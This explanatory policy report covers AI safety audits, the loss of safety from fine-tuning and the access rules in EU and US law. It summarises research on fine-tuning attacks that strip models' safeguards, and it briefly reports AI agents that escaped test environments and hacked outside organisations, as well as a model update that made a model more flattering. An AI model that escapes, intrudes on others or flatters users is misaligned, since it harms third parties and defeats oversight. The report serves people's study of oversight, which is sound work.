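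A full audit after every change would be impractical because companies constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software. It could also delay urgent fixes. A company could instead release an urgent fix immediately and have the auditor repeat the affected tests within days. The old finding would be marked as suspended until those tests are done.

Each new version should be compared with the one the auditor tested, not just with the version before it. Suppose the rules require a new audit when the refusal rate falls by more than one percentage point. If each version is compared only with the previous one, ten updates that each lower the rate by half a point could reduce it from 99% to 94% without triggering an audit.

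If servers report their hashes through attestation, software can suspend an audit finding as soon as a hash changes. If the finding also depends on the share of requests that a router sends to other models, the auditor needs the company's routing logs, checked against a random sample of proofs or re-runs, because that share has no hash.

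## Who answers for a model that its users have modified?

Customers can also make an audit out of date. If a software firm fine-tunes an audited model on medical records, the audit is weak evidence about how the new version behaves. Recent measurements show that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The firm that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to check for this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, it generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and very few firms that modify models use that much.

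### Fine-tuning with and without the developer

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's interface, the company keeps the weights and receives the training data. It can reject the data, keep a record of the data and the tuned model, test the tuned model and shut it down. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that gets the training file, the original model and the tuned one, and rates the risk of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent checks whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests and whether any bad behaviour has spread beyond the subject of the training.

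This screening can fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that carefully designed training data can make a model harmful without setting off a company's data filters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service. The paper points out that the company can at least detect such an attack and cut off access.

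The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because people modify their copies on their own machines. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a count that excludes private copies. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

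### How fine-tuning changes safety

Fine-tuning a model on medical, legal or programming data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even when the data contains nothing harmful, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeTune*. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes this effect after training on 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages about bookings. The rate of strong refusals, averaged over several chat models, fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages contained personal information.

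A likely reason is that such data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so training pushes the model towards answering and never rewards it for refusing. Seth and colleagues also describe a theory that refusal depends on a small set of directions in the parameters, which ordinary training overwrites. Other researchers dispute this because they find that safety and ability don't separate so neatly.

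Someone who modifies a model can easily miss the loss of safeguards if they test only the skill they wanted to improve. *SPQR* (2025) found that after harmless fine-tuning, image generators often produced pictures that looked as good and matched the prompts as closely as before, but harmful output returned.

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that many improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one medical model gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than the model it came from, while another gave them 35.8 points less often. The second model's developers had included safety examples in its training data. It also had more room to improve, because the model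 it came from gave unsafe responses 59.7% of the time.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that compliance with harmful prompts quadrupled for some combinations of training language and test language. A firm that fine-tunes a model in one language and tests it only in English could miss such a change.

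These figures are less precise than they look. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety prompts incoherently, and that automated judges were unreliable on such answers. The choice of benchmark or judge could change the conclusion. A refusal rate is also only a partial measure of safety, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. But these problems don't make the original audit a better guide to the modified model. Someone still has to test the new version if nobody can predict even whether the modification will make it more or less safe.

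### Safeguards that survive modification

Researchers have so far had little success building safeguards that fine-tuning can't easily remove. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

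Trying many settings matters because a defence may withstand one attack and fail against a slightly different one. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in other researchers' tests the best defences withstood several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that attacking even a model that withstood thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

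Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for an attacker to draw out. Casper and colleagues think this works best for whole scientific fields. One filter for biological risks used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to do little for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, and it may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One version also did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful modification take more work.

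Before a model is released, an auditor can fine-tune a copy for harm to estimate what a hostile modifier could achieve. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model with known reports of such tests. An audit that covers only the original version leaves out the versions that attackers are most likely to use.

### What open and closed weights each make possible

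Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without asking permission and repeat another auditor's tests on an identical file years later. They cannot repeat tests on a closed model once the company has withdrawn that version. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of frontier models, acknowledge that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and depend less on a few companies.

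Users who can modify a model can produce far more versions than auditors could examine. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but worry about highly motivated attackers. They add that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect it.

A closed model has one identifiable company behind it, which can fix or withdraw the model, including the versions that customers have tuned. However, outsiders can examine those versions only if the company lets them. They may not even know that a bank's chatbot, for example, runs on a tuned model.

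Toh and Jain, who write for the SAFE AI Foundation, an advocacy group, would make access depend on risk. Anyone could download models of limited ability for learning, researchers would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, without downloading them. Independent bodies would assign models to these tiers, and auditors would have their own access. Auditors need that access because withholding the weights would otherwise end independent inspection of the riskiest models. Within each tier, Toh and Jain would give the broadest access to models whose safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Judging by the results from Hossain and colleagues, few if any current models would qualify.

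### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose a developer publishes a model, a software firm fine-tunes it on medical records, and a hospital uses the tuned model in a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The chatbot then recommends a dangerous dose. An investigator could send the same question many times to the original model, to the tuned model alone, and to the tuned model with the hospital's system prompt and documents. If the original recommends the dose just as often, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. If the error first appears in the tuned model alone, the investigator can examine the firm's training first, and if it appears only with the hospital's prompt and documents, the investigator can start with those.

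Sometimes the cause is shared. The original model may contain a backdoor that the firm's training happens to activate, or the firm may weaken a safeguard that the hospital then relies on without testing it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several countries, which gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

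A sensible division would hold each party responsible for what it controls:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, training data and documentation | Faults in the original, and tests of how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards |
| Company that hosts fine-tuning | The customer's access, the training process and the tuned weights | Screening data, keeping records and withdrawing dangerous versions |
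| Modifier | The new training data and the choice of method | Testing the new version and documenting what changed |
| Deployer | The system prompt, filters, connected tools and users | Choosing a tested version, checking it in its real setting and keeping logs |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. Seth and colleagues consider the developer that fine-tuned the model best placed to measure and repair a loss of safety, because the loss is in that developer's version, not the original. Some repairs take seconds and need only the tuned model and two reference versions, but others need the fine-tuning data, which the original developer may never see.

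Publishing a model's weights shouldn't end the developer's responsibility. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should build safeguards into open models, although the methods are still at an early stage. People who modify a model also need to know what the developer tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" whose findings apply only to one checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. This would stop a firm from presenting the original model's test results as its own. It would do little about an anonymous uploader who ignores the card, so deployers should be wary of models without one.

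### The one-third threshold

Under guidelines published in July 2025 by the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

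For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵

Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a third of the compute corresponds to roughly a third of the data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. At 200 tokens each, the 5,000 pairs of booking messages would contain 1 million tokens, so a firm could train on all of them 4 million times and still be below the threshold.

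A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Someone who used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model above would therefore cross the threshold only if they didn't know and couldn't estimate its original compute.

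A modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act treats the modified model the same way, and the modifier must also notify the Commission. A modifier below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, such as a medical chatbot built on the model.

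The guidelines leave two cases unclear. The first is fine-tuning through a company's interface, where either the company or its customer could be the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which points towards the company. The second is repeated modification. Four rounds of 3 × 10²⁴ operations total 1.2 × 10²⁵, but each is below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such rounds together.

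The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Is compute a good measure of change?

A compute threshold has practical advantages. Modifiers can estimate their compute before starting, and a high threshold spares small firms and hobbyists from paperwork meant for large developers. Compute is also a reasonable sign of added ability, since teaching a model many new skills usually takes a lot of training.

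The compute threshold is a poor indicator of whether a modified model has become less safe. Training on the 5,000 pairs of booking messages greatly reduced refusals, although it requires only a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Quantisation can change a model's behaviour without any further training.

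In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues treat compute as one of several possible proxies and say only experiments can show how well it predicts changes in behaviour. They note that removing skills or knowledge is much easier than adding them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

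They would prefer to measure the change directly. An evaluator would score the original and modified models on several broad abilities and add up the absolute differences. If the original scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 and the modified model scored 4, 5, 3 and 2, the distance would be 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Regulators would still have to decide how large a distance makes a model new. Successive changes in the same direction add up under this measure, which would help with repeated small modifications.

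But a distance based only on abilities could miss a loss of safety. In the multilingual tests, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that changes in safety did not track general ability scores. Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, matter at least as much as abilities to anyone relying on a safety audit. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also measure propensities, but leave this to future work.

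The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is also true of many small modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

The one-third rule may still work for deciding who has to document a model, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether an old audit still applies. A hospital could require new safety tests whenever the weights change, however little compute the modifier used. The firm would have to spend some time and money on the tests, but they could be limited to the hospital's intended uses and the safeguards it relies on. A hobbyist who modifies a private copy and never shares it would not have to do anything.

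## What do laws and public commitments require?

Among European and American laws, only the European Union's AI Act expressly lets a public authority demand the parameters of a leading AI model. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026, but by early December it had announced only requests for information. California requires companies to publish documents about their models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will add annual outside audits in 2028. The White House Accord asks for outside auditors sooner, but companies joined it voluntarily.

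These rules are weakest on changes made after an audit. Most require a report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, so they probably don't cover an edited system prompt.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or identifying people. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

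The European Commission can start by asking developers for the documents the EU AI Act makes them write, and for any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the rule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies face fines if they fail to answer or if their answers are incomplete or misleading.

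The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office is investigating systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

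Article 92 doesn't mention model weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how these evaluations work, does. It also lists programming interfaces, internal access, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. This last item presumably includes reading and steering activations. Access may extend to everything the company's own employees have. Evaluators asked OpenAI for that level of access in September and didn't get it in November.

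A company could argue in court that the EU AI Act doesn't allow the Commission to demand model weights. Article 92 is worded broadly enough that the Commission would have a good answer, but no court has ruled on this. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand the weights just to measure a gap in approval rates.

The regulation also addresses some problems outside auditors have had. Companies may not impose technical limits that materially hinder testing, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the interface it uses. It can also make a company switch off any logging that would record its tests, which would keep the test questions secret without a secure enclave. However, a company would also use logs to notice someone copying its weights, so Hurel and colleagues recommended keeping them.

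The Commission chooses its experts through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically exclude anyone, which matters because the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models got it through agreements with the developers.

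The rules cover later changes in much less detail. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, but neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires them to announce each new version. The Commission may reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly, or if the developer gave it incorrect information. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and by then the model may have been out of service for years. The regulation doesn't require developers to keep old checkpoints.

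The public may learn little from an evaluation. The regulation protects business secrets and contains no duty to publish the results.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, and the Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

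Signatories to the code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's summary of a description by the auditing organisation AVERI. The code doesn't define "adequate" precisely, so Charnock and colleagues had to interpret it themselves. It also lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

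The code addresses changes to models more directly than the Act does. A signatory must update a model's risk report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. The signatory sends the report to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

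This would catch a large jump in ability. It might not have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users, because the company decides whether a change is material, and OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle.

### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission said it would continue to rely first on informal compliance talks with developers and use its formal powers where talks weren't enough.

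On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

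In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

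Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, and the agents escaped from test environments. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers would be weakest while developers use new models internally, which is when Apollo Research and others most want outside scrutiny.

On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission can demand access to a model without first opening a formal investigation. None of these reports mentions such a demand, so the power to obtain weights remains untested.

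### High-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the Act gives different rights to regulators and to the private bodies that certify some products. *Article 74*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives national authorities full access to a system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, where they need them. These authorities can demand source code only if it is necessary to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough.

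The EU AI Act classes AI that a bank uses to decide on loans as high-risk. Under Article 74, the bank's financial regulator could read the documentation, examine the training data and, as a last resort, read the source code. But how the model treats an applicant depends mostly on its parameters, which the article doesn't mention. The EU's general product-safety rules give authorities access to embedded software, which may partly fill this gap.

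The certifying bodies have a clearer right of access. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets them examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once they have exhausted all other reasonable means. They can also run their own tests, visit the premises where the company develops the system, and carry out periodic audits. But few companies will need outside certification, which mainly concerns biometric systems and products such as medical devices. For most sensitive uses outside regulated products, including loans and hiring, companies assess their own systems.

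Annex VII also has the strictest rule on changes. A company must tell the certifying body when it plans or discovers a change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether to repeat the assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The rule covers more than changes to parameters. It would also apply to an altered prompt that could affect compliance, or to a server fault like the ones that degraded Claude in 2025, once the company noticed it. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the Act applies the right to see parameters but leaves changes to the system largely to the rules for those products.

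These rules have little effect yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendments to the EU AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026. The amendments postponed the main requirements by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as lending and biometrics, and by one year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but authorities can't enforce the postponed requirements until those dates.

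The same amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office can order a developer to provide access and explanations and to preserve data and documents, which would help an investigator who arrives after an update. It can also appoint outside auditors and question staff during inspections. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American companies do much of their development elsewhere. If it finds a violation, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision.

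Businesses that build on someone else's system get some access too. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a high-risk product, the original company will have to give it documentation, a list of known failures and "targeted technical access" for testing. The original company can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting customers from using its system for high-risk purposes. This rule is separate from the one-third compute threshold for modified general-purpose models.

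### Three American states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these laws as relying on documents that developers create and on their own reports of compliance.

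Neither law gives outsiders a right to examine a model. California can penalise a company for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an official reading a transparency report has no direct way to check it against the model. The state relies partly on employees who can. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and they can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Employees usually have far more access than any auditor, but they also risk more by reporting a problem.

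Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework also does not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

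The audit checks whether a company complies with the law's requirements for its framework, not whether its models are safe in general. If the company promises in its framework that staff will test whether every model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can look for records of those tests. She might need to repeat some tests but would seldom need gradients. A company with a vague framework would probably have an easier audit than one that made specific promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

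It is unclear how much of a model auditors in Illinois will see. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) refers to requirements on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication, but doesn't mention weights or source code. Companies must publish a high-level summary of each audit.

Illinois also requires developers to regularly send its emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models only internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. California requires similar summaries. These duties cover a period that the EU's exemption for research and testing may leave out. However, the state receives the company's summary, not the evidence behind it.

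The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $1.5 billion for one with $50 billion.

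All three states require their reports for new or substantially modified models. Fine-tuning that adds major abilities should count as a substantial modification. Changing a filter or the share of requests a router diverts probably wouldn't, though either change could invalidate an audit finding.

### The White House Accord and the federal bills

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 asks AI companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards they will be audited against.

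The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells these assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is sound and applies equally to access. One company's auditor might test unreleased checkpoints while another's reads policy documents. The findings go to an independent committee of the company's board, and Desai mentions no duty to publish them.

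OpenAI counts its November agreements with evaluators towards its commitments under the Accord, but its dispute with Apollo Research shows that a general promise of outside assessment does little to settle what the assessors can see.

Members of Congress have proposed three AI laws, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator could presumably withhold approval until it had seen enough of the model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

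### Should the law compel access?

Companies object to compulsory access mainly because it could expose trade secrets. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to remove the AI Act's provisions on access to source code. The EU granted industry a delay but kept those provisions and extended them to the AI Office. Civil-society groups still consider the amendments a serious retreat. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the amendments weaken the Act and encourage further lobbying.

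The EU addresses the secrecy objection by requiring outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss experts who don't comply. These rules give a company more protection than an informal understanding with an evaluator.

Security is a stronger objection when an authority wants its own copy of the weights, because a government office may protect them less well than the developer does. But the Commission's rules refer to "access to model weights", which doesn't have to mean having a copy. Evaluators could work on the developer's machines or in an enclave.

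The cost of an audit matters less for the companies that Illinois covers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of revenue for a company just above the state's $500 million threshold. Smaller developers might struggle to pay that, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude them. A revenue threshold largely avoids this problem, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

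The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory audits can become a formality. An auditor whose client can replace her has a reason to accept a narrow scope and write a mild report. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Testing methods are also immature, and a legal duty to hire an auditor won't improve them. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

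Supporters of compulsory access reply that voluntary access has a worse version of the same problem, because an auditor who works by permission can lose it. METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected what it published, and Apollo Research could complain about the scope of its work at OpenAI but couldn't enlarge it. The AI Office also received voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, but when it found them inadequate, it had the legal power to demand more. An evaluator without that power could only have asked again or stopped.

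The two sides are partly arguing about different problems. The risk of capture depends mostly on who chooses and pays the auditor, while the need for permission depends on who decides what she sees. A law can address either problem without addressing the other. Illinois makes audits compulsory but lets the company hire the auditor, so the audits remain exposed to capture. The Commission picks its own experts and can demand access for them, which deals with both problems, but it may rarely use this power, and the public may never see the results.

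Brundage has suggested ways to reduce capture without relying on a regulator's staff. According to MINT Research, he proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, or pay for their own audits without choosing the auditor. He was most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting into a system where audited companies pay and standards are weak. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how strictly to interpret "independent", and the companies in the Accord have until the end of December to choose their auditors.

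### The regimes compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who may demand access | Parameters or source code | Later changes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission, with experts it appoints | Both | Developers keep documentation current | No duty to publish evaluations |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | Nobody, though signatories promise evaluators adequate access | Not specified | Updated risk report after a material change | A summary of the report at most |
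| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, regulators: main requirements delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Source code as a last resort | No general duty to report each change to the regulator | Entries in an EU database, and AI Office decisions on violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, certifying bodies: same delay | The body assessing the system | Parameters as a last resort | Any change that could affect compliance, with separate rules for regulated products | The body reports to the company |
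| California SB 53: in force | Nobody | Neither | Report on each new or substantially modified model | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Nobody | Neither | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315: from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | An auditor the company hires | Not mentioned in the official summary | Report on each new or substantially modified model | Frameworks, transparency reports and audit summaries |
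| White House Accord: voluntary, auditors due by December 31, 2026 | An auditor the company hires, on agreed terms | No common standard | Companies monitor risks themselves | No publication duty that Desai mentions |
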